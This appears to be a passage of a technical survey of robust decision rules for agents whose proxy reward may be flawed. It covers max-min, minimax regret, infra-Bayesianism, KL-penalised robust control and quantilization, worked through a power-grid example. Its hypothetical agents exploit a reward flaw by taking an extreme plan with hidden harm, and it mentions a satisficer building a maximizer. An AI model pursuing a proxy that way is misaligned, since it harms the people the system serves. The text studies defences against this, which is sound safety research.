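*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formulates the same problem for agents that act over many steps. It replaces π(a) with the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state and action. The algorithm alternates between searching for a reward under which the current policy scores poorly and improving the policy under that reward. The paper also shows that this form covers a common safety constraint, in which an agent has to keep certain quantities below fixed limits. In that case, the opponent chooses how heavily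 to penalize any excess.

Liu and colleagues suggest using a ball as the set, meaning all rewards within a chosen distance of the estimated one. The protection this gives depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the set allows each plan's score to be wrong by up to 5. The worst scores are then −4, −1 and 5, so the agent still takes the extreme plan. Any other allowance gives the same result because it lowers all three scores equally.

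With ordinary Euclidean distance, the opponent has a limited amount of error to divide among the plans. It does the most damage by putting that error on the plans the agent takes most often, so the agent protects itself by spreading its choices. As the ball grows, the policy approaches an even random choice among the three plans, so the agent takes the extreme plan about a third of the time. Neither set accounts for the suspicion that the extreme plan has the wrong score. To guard against that, the set has to allow larger errors for the extreme plan than for routine maintenance.

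### The worst case depends on the zero point

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, a utility function is unique only up to a positive linear transformation, so multiplying it by any positive number and adding any constant does not change the preferences it represents. This is harmless in their theory because the same function u applies in every state. When the objective is the unknown, each state has its own utility function, and each can be rescaled separately.

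| Plan | Proxy is sound | Flaw is real | Flaw is real, plus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Good | 4 | 4 | 104 |
| Extreme | 10 | −50 | 50 |

The last two columns represent the same preferences, since they differ only by the 100 added to every score. If the agent compares the sound proxy with the original flawed reward, it takes the good plan. If it uses the version with 100 added, the worst scores are 1, 4 and 10, and it takes the extreme plan. The scores in that version are so high that the opponent never chooses it, so the agent is no longer protected against a loss of 60.

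Adding 100 to one candidate doesn't change which plan an averaging agent chooses, because it raises every plan's average equally. But averaging is sensitive to scale. Dividing the flawed reward by 100 raises the credence at which the agent abandons the extreme plan from 0.1 to about 0.92.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues met the zero-point problem in their lava experiments and concluded that their cautious robots had to compare each reward with something. A natural choice is the reference policy. Each plan's score is then its gain over that policy under the same candidate. The reference policy averages about 1.3 under either candidate, so the good plan gains about 2.7 under both, while the extreme plan gains 8.7 or loses 51.2, depending on the candidate. Adding 100 to a candidate raises the scores of the plan and the reference policy equally, so the constant cancels and the agent takes the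 good plan wherever each candidate's zero is set.

This repair also guarantees that the agent never adopts a policy that does worse than the reference policy under any reward in the set, because the reference policy's gain over itself is always zero.

However, the baseline has to be something people trust. Suppose the agent measured gains over the extreme plan instead. The good plan would score −6 if the proxy is sound and 54 if it isn't, while the extreme plan would score 0 either way, so the agent would take the extreme plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, with two actions, the agent picks the one that scores zero unless the other is better under every candidate objective. They compared three baselines: the robot's starting state, its average behaviour in training, and the rewards available on other paths. Behaviour in training worked best, which they attributed to the similarity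 between the training and test maps. They expected the best choice to vary from case to case.

### Scale is harder to fix

Measuring gains over a baseline fixes the zero point of each candidate objective but not its scale. Suppose plan A gains 3 over the reference policy under one candidate and 1 under another, while plan B gains 2 under both. A's worst gain is 1 and B's is 2, so the agent chooses B. If the second candidate is multiplied by 5, A's worst gain becomes 3 while B's stays at 2, so the agent chooses A.

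Rescaling every candidate objective so that its worst plan scores 0 and its best scores 1 can make the agent reckless. In the three-plan example, the scores become 0, 0.33 and 1 if the proxy is sound, and 0.94, 1 and 0 if the flaw is real. The max-min policy then takes the extreme plan 40 percent of the time and the good plan otherwise, which guarantees an expected score of 0.6. It takes that risk because rescaling treats the 54-point gap between the best and worst plans when the flaw is real as equal to the 9-point gap when the proxy is sound.

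Two reference outcomes, each with the same score under every candidate, would fix both zero and scale. In the power-grid example, every candidate scores routine maintenance at 1 and the repair of the weak spot at 4, so rescaling only one candidate would make those scores differ. Designers could set this up deliberately by choosing two familiar outcomes and fixing the score of each across all candidates. This assumes that the step from one outcome to the other matters equally under every candidate. Observing choices can't test that assumption, because each person's choices reveal only the relative sizes of their own preferences.

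Hansen and Sargent suggest that a utility function that depends on an unknown state is arguably shorthand for some later consequence that the model leaves out. If designers can name that consequence, such as hours without power, they can score it on one scale for all the candidates. This works when they are unsure how the plans affect what they care about, but not when they are unsure which consequences matter.

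### Minimax regret

Another way to remove the zero point is to compare each policy with the best that the agent could have done. If V_T(π) is the average reward of policy π when T is the true reward, the regret is

Regret(π, T) = max over π′ of V_T(π′) − V_T(π),

and the agent chooses the policy whose largest regret over the set is smallest. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this rule to incompletely specified rewards. They credit the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

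| Plan | Regret if the proxy is sound | Regret if the flaw is real | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Good | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Extreme | 0 | 54 | 54 |

A regret-minimizing agent that must settle on one plan takes the good one. If it can randomize, it does slightly better by taking the extreme plan 10 percent of the time. Its average regret is then 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 if the proxy is sound and 0.1 × 54 = 5.4 if the flaw is real. The max-min agent never takes the extreme plan, since any chance of doing so lowers its worst average reward. The regret-minimizing agent accepts a drop in that reward from 4 to −1.4 to lower its worst regret by 0.6. Designers who care mainly about avoiding disaster would not want this trade, and they could prevent it here by forbidding the agent to randomize.

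The figure of 5.4 is also the most that a truthful answer from the engineers could be worth to an averaging agent. This is because, for any prior, the lowest expected regret equals the value of learning the true reward before acting, and the least favourable prior is the one that makes this value largest. An agent with a high minimax regret therefore has good reason to ask the engineers.

Regret still depends on scale. If someone divides the flawed reward by 100, the agent takes the extreme plan about 92 percent of the time. Regret also depends on which plans the agent considers. Suppose the agent must pick one plan, and someone adds a reckless plan worth 70 if the proxy is sound and −200 if it isn't. The worst regrets become 69 for the ordinary plan, 66 for the good plan, 60 for the extreme plan and 204 for the reckless one. The agent now switches from the good plan to the extreme one because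 of an option it doesn't take. Max-min avoids this problem because adding a plan doesn't change the worst scores of the others. Under regret, an agent that keeps inventing bolder plans could become less cautious.

Regan and Boutilier nevertheless prefer regret, because max-min can reject a policy for doing badly under a reward that makes every policy do badly. Regret counts a low score against a policy only if some other policy would have done better under the same reward. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) likewise presents regret as a way to get robust policies that are not overly conservative.

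### Asking the questions that matter

In Regan and Boutilier's method, the agent starts with an upper and a lower bound for the reward of each action in each state. It asks the user yes-or-no questions, such as whether a particular reward is at least 5, and each answer halves that reward's remaining range. It asks about rewards that are both very uncertain and important, either to its current policy or to the policy that the imaginary opponent would compare with it.

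In tests on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, the regret-based agent found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average and could prove that it had an optimal one after fewer than 100. About 68 percent of the original uncertainty about rewards remained at that point, but it concerned rewards that didn't affect the choice of policy. In a problem about sharing computing resources between servers, with 900 combinations of state and action, the regret-based agent asked about 12 percent of the combinations, while an agent that chose its questions by the max-min rule asked about 68 percent.

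After the first few questions, the regret-based agent achieved a better worst-case value than the max-min agents, although max-min agents try to maximize that value, because its questions removed the uncertainty that mattered. The comparison favours regret for learning about a reward, but it is weaker evidence of how either rule performs when nobody can answer questions. The simulated users also always answered correctly, and the initial bounds always contained the true reward.

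### Sets that are too large or too small

The max-min rule gives an unlikely candidate as much influence as a likely one. Suppose somebody adds a candidate reward under which the good plan has a hidden loss of 5. The plan's worst score falls to −1, and the agent goes back to routine maintenance. An averaging agent that gave the new candidate a credence of 0.001 would deduct only 0.005 from the plan's score. If the list allows unlimited losses for every plan, the max-min agent is paralysed. Hansen and Sargent warn that focusing only on bad possibilities can produce extreme policies that perform poorly in more normal conditions.

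Defenders of the rule reply that evidence should limit which objectives are in the set. Regan and Boutilier build their set from experts' bounds, answers to questions and observed behaviour. One can also limit how far the models in the set may differ from a trusted model, as robust control does with KL divergence.

A limit on average error can serve the same purpose. If hidden costs average at most 0.06 under the reference policy, as in the earlier example, the worst scores of the three plans are 0.93, 3.39 and −50. An agent choosing a single plan then picks the good one. Unlike a uniform error allowance, this limit allows far more error in the extreme plan than in the other two.

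A narrow set has the opposite weakness, because the guarantee covers only rewards inside it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots with only a sample of candidate rewards were substantially more reliable when they judged each step of a path by the worst candidate for that step than when they judged the whole path by a single worst candidate. They suggest this is probably because a single candidate would have to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once, and a limited sample may not contain one. Switching candidates between steps made up for some of what the sample had missed.

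### Infra-Bayesianism

A learning agent has to narrow its set as evidence arrives, and infra-Bayesianism is an attempt at a general theory of how to do so. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy proposed it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* to deal with environments that don't match any of the agent's hypotheses. Agents in the real world usually face this problem because the world is too complex for them to model in full.

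Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces the basic version, in which each hypothesis is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. A hypothesis can therefore describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it can limit a machine's payout rate to between 40 and 80 percent without specifying how the rate varies. The agent can assign ordinary probabilities to different hypotheses, but it assumes the worst about whatever each one leaves open.

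If a max-min agent updates its beliefs by simply discarding the possibilities it has ruled out, its worst case may change, leading it to abandon an earlier plan. The infra-Bayesian update records the value the agent would have obtained in the discarded cases and adds it to later evaluations, so that the agent's later choices stay consistent with the original plan.

Researchers have studied this kind of learning in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) looks for algorithms whose regret stays bounded for every hypothesis in a class. As *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains, the learner only has to match the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is easier than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight. But it also has to learn which set of distributions it is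 facing.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a bandit problem with a trap. One option paid out 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, but in risky worlds the better option also had some chance of a loss of 1,000. When 99 percent of the worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that put the probability of a risky world at only 1 percent suffered a catastrophe in 65 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct probability did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one.

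When only 1 percent of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The max-min approach helped when the prior was badly wrong but led to much higher regret when the prior was right. These agents also observed the loss of 1,000 whenever it occurred, whereas an agent with a misspecified reward might not.

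## Putting a price on distance from a trusted model

The max-min rule guards equally against every model in its ambiguity set and ignores every model outside it. An agent that mostly trusts one model could instead guard less against other models the further they are from the trusted one. Control engineers and economists worked out how to do this, using KL divergence to measure distance.

### From control engineering to economics

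A controller is the part of a machine that reads the sensors and sets the machine's actions, like an autopilot. By the 1970s engineers could compute the best controller for a given mathematical model of a machine and its noise. If that controller can measure everything it needs, it keeps the machine stable even when the model has a fairly large error, such as when the machine responds only a little more than half as strongly as the model predicts.

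In 1978 a two-variable counterexample showed that no such tolerance is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the machine's condition from noisy measurements. The controller is optimal for its model, but for some settings a tiny error in the assumed strength of the response, in either direction, makes the machine unstable. Engineers had sometimes used those settings to try to make their controllers less sensitive.

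Robust control designs for a family of models around one trusted model, and Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the approach into economics. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) describes a decision maker who surrounds a trusted but approximate model with others that are hard to distinguish from it using limited data. As in the max-min rule, an imaginary opponent then picks the worst of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory leaves the choice of the set open, but robust control defines it with just the trusted model and one number.

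### A budget or a price

Let q be the reference model, which gives a probability to each possible state of the world, and let u be the value of a plan in each state. The opponent replaces q with another model p to make the plan look as bad as possible. Something has to restrain the opponent, and there are two standard ways to do it.

Constraint preferences give the opponent a budget η. The value of a plan is

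C(u) = min E_p[u] over all p with KL(p‖q) ≤ η.

Multiplier preferences let the opponent choose any model but charge a price θ for each unit of KL divergence:

M(u) = min over p of { E_p[u] + θ KL(p‖q) }.

A high θ means that the agent trusts its reference model. As θ grows without limit, M(u) approaches the ordinary expected value under q. As θ falls towards zero, M(u) approaches the worst value in any state to which q gives positive probability. The budget η has the opposite effect, since a larger η makes the agent more cautious.

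### The worst-case model

The multiplier problem has a simple exact solution. Define a tilted model p* by

p*ᵢ = qᵢ exp(−uᵢ/θ) / Z, where Z = Σᵢ qᵢ exp(−uᵢ/θ).

Compared with q, the tilted model gives more probability to states in which the plan does badly. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives uᵢ = −θ log(p*ᵢ/qᵢ) − θ log Z. If we substitute this into the quantity that the opponent minimizes, we find that for any p

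E_p[u] + θ KL(p‖q) = −θ log Z + θ KL(p‖p*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when p equals p*. So the opponent picks p*, and the plan is worth

M(u) = −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)].

The definition of M(u) also provides a guarantee. Under any model p, the plan's expected value is at least M(u) − θ KL(p‖q). An agent that maximizes M(u) is therefore raising a floor under its performance, and the floor drops by θ for each unit of distance from the reference model. (Reinforcement learning for language models often uses the same formula for another purpose, with the KL divergence measuring how far the agent's own policy has moved.)

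The final formula contains no opponent, and QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty* explains that it also describes someone who trusts q completely but has an extra dislike of risk. If u is normally distributed under q with mean μ and variance σ², the formula reduces to μ − σ²/(2θ), the mean minus a penalty for variance. Economists have used this equivalence to reinterpret financial data. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* describes work by Barillas, Hansen and Sargent in which modest doubts about a model have the same effect on choices and asset prices as a large amount of risk aversion.

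### The three plans again

Suppose the power-grid agent's reference model gives the feared flaw a credence of 0.05. The ordinary and good plans are worth 1 and 4 whether or not the flaw is real, so the opponent gains nothing by changing the probabilities and these values stay the same at any θ. The extreme plan is worth 10 or −50, which gives

M = 10 − θ log(0.95 + 0.05 exp(60/θ)).

| θ | Probability of the flaw in the worst-case model | Value of the extreme plan |
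|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (full trust) | 0.05 | 7 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 6.0 |
| 44 | 0.17 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.51 | −3.4 |
| 10 | 0.96 | −20.5 |
| 1 | Almost 1 | −47.0 |

An agent that must settle on one plan takes the good one when θ is below about 44. We can roughly check the value of −20.5 at θ = 10 by supposing that the opponent makes the flaw certain. The plan would then score −50, but the opponent would incur a penalty of 10 × log 20, or about 30, for a total of about −20. The opponent does slightly better by stopping at a probability of 0.96, which gives −20.5.

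A simple variance penalty would be less cautious than the exact formula. The extreme plan has a mean of 7 and a variance of 171, so at θ = 10 the formula for normal distributions would value it at −1.6. An agent using that formula would accept the plan whenever θ was above 28.5. The exact formula gives a lower value because the risk is lopsided, with a small chance of a very large loss.

Under constraint preferences, the extreme plan is worth 10 − 60p, where p is the highest probability of the flaw that the budget allows. It falls below the good plan once the opponent can push p above 0.1. The KL divergence between a probability of 0.1 and one of 0.05 is

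0.1 × log(0.1/0.05) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.95) ≈ 0.0207.

The budget is measured in nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. A budget above 0.0207 nats makes the agent refuse the extreme plan.

The multiplier agent is much more sensitive than an averaging agent to a small credence in the flaw. At θ = 10, it abandons the extreme plan at a credence of about 0.002, compared with 0.1 for the averaging agent. But if its credence is zero, it has no protection at any θ, because the KL divergence is infinite for any model that gives the flaw a positive probability. It also has no protection against a flaw in the good plan that nobody has thought of, because the opponent in this example can only change the weights on two listed rewards.

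Designers can partly deal with this by using a reference model that leaves some uncertainty about every score. Suppose the true value of the good plan is normally distributed with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. At θ = 10, the plan is then worth 4 − 4/20 = 3.8. A less familiar plan with a standard deviation of 10 would lose 5 points instead of 0.2. This approach works only if extreme losses are rare enough. If hidden losses have a heavy tail under the reference model, the average of exp(−u/θ) can be infinite, and a plan with such losses is then worth minus infinity at every finite θ. If all of an agent's plans have such losses, it can't rank them.

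The zero-point problem from the max-min rule also returns. If someone adds 100 to every score under the flawed reward, the opponent favours the model in which the proxy is sound. At θ = 10 the extreme plan is worth 10.5 and the good plan 4.5, so the agent takes the extreme plan. Measuring each plan's gain over the reference policy again fixes this.

### Same worst case, different ranking

Under constraint preferences, the opponent applies the same exponential tilt to the reference model, but stops when the budget runs out. The Lagrange multiplier on the budget replaces θ and measures how much further the plan's worst-case value would fall if the budget were slightly larger. For any single risky plan, some value of θ therefore gives the same worst-case model as a given budget. That value differs between plans, so the two kinds of preferences can rank plans differently.

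With a budget of 0.0207, the opponent raises the probability of the flaw to 0.1, and the extreme plan ties with the good one at 4. Setting a price θ of about 80 instead leads to the same worst-case model, but the extreme plan is then worth about 5.7, so the multiplier agent prefers it to the good plan. The difference is the opponent's penalty, 80 × 0.0207 or about 1.7, which is added to the value of the extreme plan. The good plan gets no such addition, because the opponent leaves the probabilities unchanged when the agent chooses it.

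The two kinds of preferences agree much more closely on the best policy. Hansen and colleagues show that the best achievable value at a price θ is the minimum, over all budgets η, of the sum of θη and the best achievable value with budget η. Christensen (2019), in *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers*, calls the two preferences observationally equivalent, although they order plans differently.

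This equivalence appears in the power-grid example if the agent may randomize. At θ = 10, the multiplier agent's best policy is to take the extreme plan about 12 percent of the time and the good plan otherwise, which averages 4.7 if the proxy is sound and −2.7 if it isn't. The opponent responds by raising the probability of the flaw to 0.1, which takes 0.0207 nats. If the opponent's budget is exactly that amount, a constraint agent is indifferent between all mixtures of the two plans, so this mixture is also one of its best policies. The multiplier value is 4 + 10 × 0.0207, or about 4.2.

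At θ = 10, the agent refuses to take the extreme plan with certainty but accepts a small probability of it, because when little is at stake, the penalty keeps the opponent from changing the probabilities by much. This is a serious weakness in an agent that is supposed to avoid disasters. Even at θ = 1, it takes the extreme plan about 1 percent of the time. Under constraint preferences, the opponent uses its whole budget however small the gamble is. QuantEcon shows this difference in graphs of equally good plans, where the curve for constraint preferences has a kink where a plan has the same payoff in every state. With any budget above 0.0207, the constraint agent gives the extreme plan zero probability. Designers who prefer a penalty could forbid randomizing, as with minimax regret.

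### The axioms behind the price

Constraint preferences and multiplier preferences are both variational preferences, in which the opponent incurs a penalty c(p) for choosing a model p. In constraint preferences, the penalty is zero within the budget and infinite beyond it. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, proves that adding one axiom, Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, singles out the multiplier penalty θ KL(p‖q), provided at least three separate events matter to the decision maker. Under this principle, if two plans have the same results whenever some event happens, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what those shared results are.

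KL divergence is the only measure of distance between models that is compatible with the sure-thing principle. In outline, the principle implies that the agent ranks plans by the average of some function φ(u) under q. Under variational preferences, adding the same constant to every plan's value in every state never changes the ranking. The only increasing functions consistent with both requirements and with aversion to uncertainty are φ(u) = u, which is ordinary expected value, and φ(u) = −exp(−u/θ), which is equivalent to the KL price by the formula derived above.

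Constraint preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence instead, which multiplier preferences violate. The agent's taste for small gambles is an example of the violation. At θ = 10, the agent prefers the good plan to the extreme plan, yet it prefers a policy that takes the extreme plan 10 percent of the time and the good plan otherwise to the good plan alone. Because the good plan has a guaranteed value, mixing it in could not reverse the preference under certainty independence. The sure-thing principle is attractive for a different reason. It lets an agent plan for each contingency separately, which matters for whether the agent sticks to its plans over time.

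Strzalecki also shows how to measure a person's θ. In Ellsberg's experiment with two urns, a person with multiplier preferences would rather bet on the urn with known proportions, and θ can be calculated from the strength of this preference. If utility equals the number of dollars, someone who values a $100 bet at $50 on the known urn and $40 on the unknown urn has a θ of about 122. But θ has the same units as utility, so doubling every reward means θ must double too to keep the same preferences, and a value such as 10 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the reward.

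### Choosing theta by detection errors

Intuition is little help in deciding whether an agent's θ should be 10 or 100. Hansen, Sargent and their coauthors usually choose it by checking whether the available data could have ruled out the worst-case model. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) uses statistical detection theory to do this, and Strzalecki calls the method heuristic.

The analyst starts with a trial value of θ and computes the corresponding worst-case model. The analyst then simulates many data sets of the same length as the real record, half from the reference model and half from the worst-case model. For each one, a test picks whichever model makes the data more likely. The share of wrong picks is the detection error probability. If it is near one half, the analyst can't use the data to tell the two models apart. If it is near zero, the agent is guarding against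 a model it could almost certainly have ruled out using the real record. The analyst adjusts θ until the probability reaches a chosen level, such as 10 or 20 percent.

Suppose engineers have audited 100 similar reward functions and found the flaw in 5 of them. With 100 audits, a test to distinguish a flaw rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent is wrong about 17 percent of the time, so it is reasonable to worry that the true rate is 10 percent. With 500 audits, the test is wrong less than 2 percent of the time, and the worry is harder to defend. At θ = 10, the worst-case model gives the flaw a probability of 96 percent. A single audit could distinguish this from 5 percent with an error rate below 5 percent, so by this standard a θ of 10 is far too pessimistic.

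All of this depends on auditors being able to see the flaw. If nobody has tried the extreme plan, a grid with the flaw and a grid without it produce the same maintenance logs and the same scores. Even trying the plan might not help, because its proxy score is 10 either way. The test is then wrong half the time however long the record is, so designers can't reject any value of θ as too pessimistic or use the method to decide where to stop. They need audits, human inspection, or a judgment about how often rewards of this kind go wrong.

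An observer can't tell how much the agent doubts its model by watching its choices either. Christensen proves that behaviour can't identify both a decision maker's benchmark model and their preferences. In the power-grid example, a multiplier agent with a credence of 0.05 in the flaw and θ = 10 values the extreme plan at −20.5, and so does an averaging agent with a credence of 0.51. An engineer who sees the agent refuse the plan can't tell whether its credence is high or it has little trust in that credence.

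### When every model on the list may be wrong

So far the agent has had a single reference model. If it has several and can't choose between them, it faces ambiguity as well as possible misspecification. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues keep the two apart. In the version of their rule that uses KL divergence, the value of a plan is

min over p of { E_p[u] + θ × min over q in Q of KL(p‖q) },

where Q is the list of models that the agent has good reasons to consider. The opponent may choose a model outside the list, but pays according to its distance from the nearest model on the list. This is the same as computing the multiplier value under each listed model and taking the lowest.

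A longer or more varied list represents more ambiguity, and a lower θ represents more fear that all the listed models are wrong. When θ is infinite, the rule becomes max-min over the list. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a max-min agent neutral towards misspecification, because it prepares for the worst model on its list but acts as though some model on the list were correct.

Suppose one auditor gives the flaw a credence of 0.02 and another 0.08. Under plain max-min, the extreme plan is worth 10 − 60 × 0.08 = 5.2, so the agent still takes it despite the auditors' disagreement. If the agent also allows for the possibility that both auditors are wrong and sets θ at 44, the extreme plan is worth only 0.8, and the agent chooses the good plan.

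The rule is based on two rankings. The first places one plan above another only if it has the higher multiplier value under every model on the list. This is safe, but it leaves many pairs of plans unranked. The second also ranks those pairs, cautiously, by comparing each plan's lowest value.

The example with two auditors mostly concerns how likely the flaw is. An agent may also be unsure what a flawed reward would leave out. To allow for that, it needs a reference model that assigns probability to many possible losses, and an opponent that can shift probability among them.

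### Concern that follows the evidence

In all these rules θ stays fixed. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent whose concern about misspecification, λ = 1/θ, grows when its models explain the data badly. The agent keeps a list of models and updates its beliefs about them by Bayes' rule. It computes a plan's multiplier value under each model and averages these values, so it fears misspecification but is neutral towards ambiguity.

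After t observations, the agent compares how well its best model fits the data with how well the best model from a much wider class fits them. The log-likelihood ratio, LLR, measures the gap, and the agent sets

λ = LLR / (c × t),

where c is a constant. If the agent's models are correct, the average gap shrinks to zero and the agent ends up maximizing expected value. If they are wrong in a way the data reveal, the gap settles at a positive number and the agent stays cautious.

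One of Lanzani's examples shows why a Bayesian might want this. A coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but the agent considers only two models, with heads at 90 percent and at 40 percent. Each round, it can bet 1 at even odds on heads or tails, or stay out. The 40 percent model fits better, so a Bayesian comes to believe it and bets on tails, losing 0.2 per round on average. For Lanzani's agent, the average gap in fit settles at 0.081. A bet on tails no longer looks worthwhile when λ is 0.405 or more, so the agent stays out for any c below 0.2.

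Lanzani proves that with a suitable c, an agent using this rule comes close to meeting two standards at once, doing at least as well in the long run as its best guaranteed payoff and having no regret when its models are correct. Ordinary Bayesian maximization and the original robust control with a fixed θ can't meet both. Rules that react much more strongly or much more weakly to unexplained data also fail in some problems. A misspecified agent that reacts too weakly ends up trusting its best-fitting model completely if its behaviour settles. One that reacts too strongly ends up following max-min over a very wide set of models.

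The changing concern can also cause cycles. In Lanzani's application to monetary policy, a central bank follows a conservative policy whose effects its models explain well, so its concern fades and it adopts a more aggressive policy. The results surprise it, and it becomes cautious again.

An agent with a misspecified reward could go through the first half of this cycle without meeting a surprise that would stop it. During years of routine maintenance, its models predict everything it observes, so its concern fades towards zero and the extreme plan's value climbs back to 7. The agent then takes the plan, and the proxy reward is 10, as expected. Lanzani's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it requires that a model which fits well under one action also fits well under the others. Good predictions about maintenance don't reveal the hidden harm of an untried method. This kind of concern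 helps with a misspecified reward only if some of the data come from people checking the true results and the agent doesn't count success with familiar actions as evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### Combining a limit with a price

The KL penalty treats all departures from the reference model alike, even when people trust some parts of the model more than others. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) introduces constrained multiplier preferences for this situation. The opponent still incurs a penalty of θ per unit of KL divergence, but may only choose models from a permitted set. In the paper's example, two teams run a medical or social experiment, and the researcher trusts only the first team's work. The permitted set requires the first team's data to follow the model, while the penalty limits how far the second team's data may depart from it. Without the penalty,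 the researcher would have to treat careful work by the second team and complete fabrication as equally plausible.

Under the axiom behind this rule, called Indirect Pareto, a decision maker should prefer an uncertain loss to a fixed one exactly when both losses can be split into two parts that meet two conditions. Someone with constraint preferences would prefer the first uncertain part to the first fixed part, and someone with multiplier preferences would prefer the second uncertain part to the second fixed part. When the permitted set consists of models that get certain averages right, the formula for the worst case is much like the one for multiplier preferences, with an extra term for each average.

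Suppose an audit of the power-grid agent convinces everyone that the probability of the flaw is at most 0.15. At θ = 10 the opponent would otherwise raise it to 0.96, but now it can only go to 0.15. The extreme plan's value rises from −20.5 to 10 − 60 × 0.15 + 10 × 0.07, or about 1.7, and the agent still chooses the good plan. If the audit had lowered the limit to 0.1, the extreme plan would be worth 4.2 and the agent would choose it. An audit can therefore relax the agent's caution about one flaw without changing the θ it uses for other doubts.

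Accounting for misspecification doesn't always change the decision. Andrews and colleagues find that when estimates are judged by squared error and the researcher puts no limits on how the model may be wrong, the standard maximum likelihood estimate remains optimal in large samples. The worst-case error is larger, but no other estimate reduces it. The choice does change in the power-grid example, because misspecification could hurt some plans much more than others.

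## Quantilization: sampling from the best fraction of ordinary actions

A multiplier agent protects itself only against flaws that are possible under its reference model, but quantilization doesn't require a list of possible flaws. The agent starts with a trusted way of acting and takes the higher-scoring actions more often, up to a fixed limit. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, presents it as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for an action that is good enough.

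### The rule

A quantilizer needs a reference policy π₀, a proxy reward R, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It then takes three steps.

1. Rank the actions by proxy reward.
2. Starting at the top, collect actions until their total probability under the reference policy reaches q. If the last action would push the total past q, count only the part that fits.
3. Pick one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to the reference probabilities counted in step 2.

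An action above the cutoff therefore has probability π₀(a)/q, and an action below it has probability zero. When q = 1, the agent imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, the agent moves towards maximizing the proxy, but only over actions that the reference policy sometimes takes.

The fraction q is a share of the reference policy's probability, not of the number of actions. A thousand variations on a dangerous plan don't fill the top tenth unless the reference policy is fairly likely to choose one of them.

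The quantilizer never takes an action more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. For a hidden cost c(a), the earlier formula for the average error then gives

Σ π(a) c(a) = Σ π₀(a) w(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(a) c(a).

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most 10 times as much hidden harm on average as the reference policy, and one with q = 0.01 causes at most 100 times as much. This limit holds even if the agent doesn't know which actions cause the harm.

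An old objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do the task, because that is a very effective way to get a good enough result. Because of the same limit, a quantilizer would rarely do this if its reference policy almost never does, as MIRI points out.

### The best policy with that guarantee

Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee earns more proxy reward. The guarantee is that the policy's average hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy, whatever the costs turn out to be. If a single action carries the entire cost, the policy can't take that action more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. Any action might be the costly one, so the same cap applies to all of them. A quantilizer earns the most proxy reward possible under these caps because it gives the action with the highest proxy reward as much probability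 as its cap allows, then does the same for the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

This makes quantilization a max-min rule. Suppose the agent knows only that hidden costs average at most k under the reference policy. The imaginary opponent then puts the whole cost on the action with the highest density ratio, which leaves the agent with

Σ π(a) R(a) − k × max w(a).

Among policies with a given maximum density ratio, a quantilizer has the largest first term, so the max-min policy is a quantilizer for some q. The limit k sets the penalty on the maximum density ratio, much as θ set the penalty on KL divergence between models.

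The formula also shows how to find the best q. The agent should keep widening the fraction as long as the next action on the list has a higher proxy reward than the value the agent can already guarantee. Each such action raises the guarantee, and widening the fraction further would lower it.

### Choosing q for the three plans

Suppose the same limit of 0.06 on average hidden cost applies to the power-grid agent. The reference policy chooses either the extreme plan or the good plan exactly a tenth of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore takes the extreme plan 1 percent of the time and the good plan 99 percent of the time. Its average proxy reward is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 10 = 4.06, and its average hidden cost is at most 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6. Its average reward after subtracting the hidden cost is therefore at least 4.06 − 0.6 = 3.46.

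| q | Probability of the extreme plan | Average proxy reward | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.001 | 1.306 | 1.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 2.53 | 2.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 4.06 | 3.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 4.12 | 2.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| 0.001 (maximization) | 1 | 10 | −50 |

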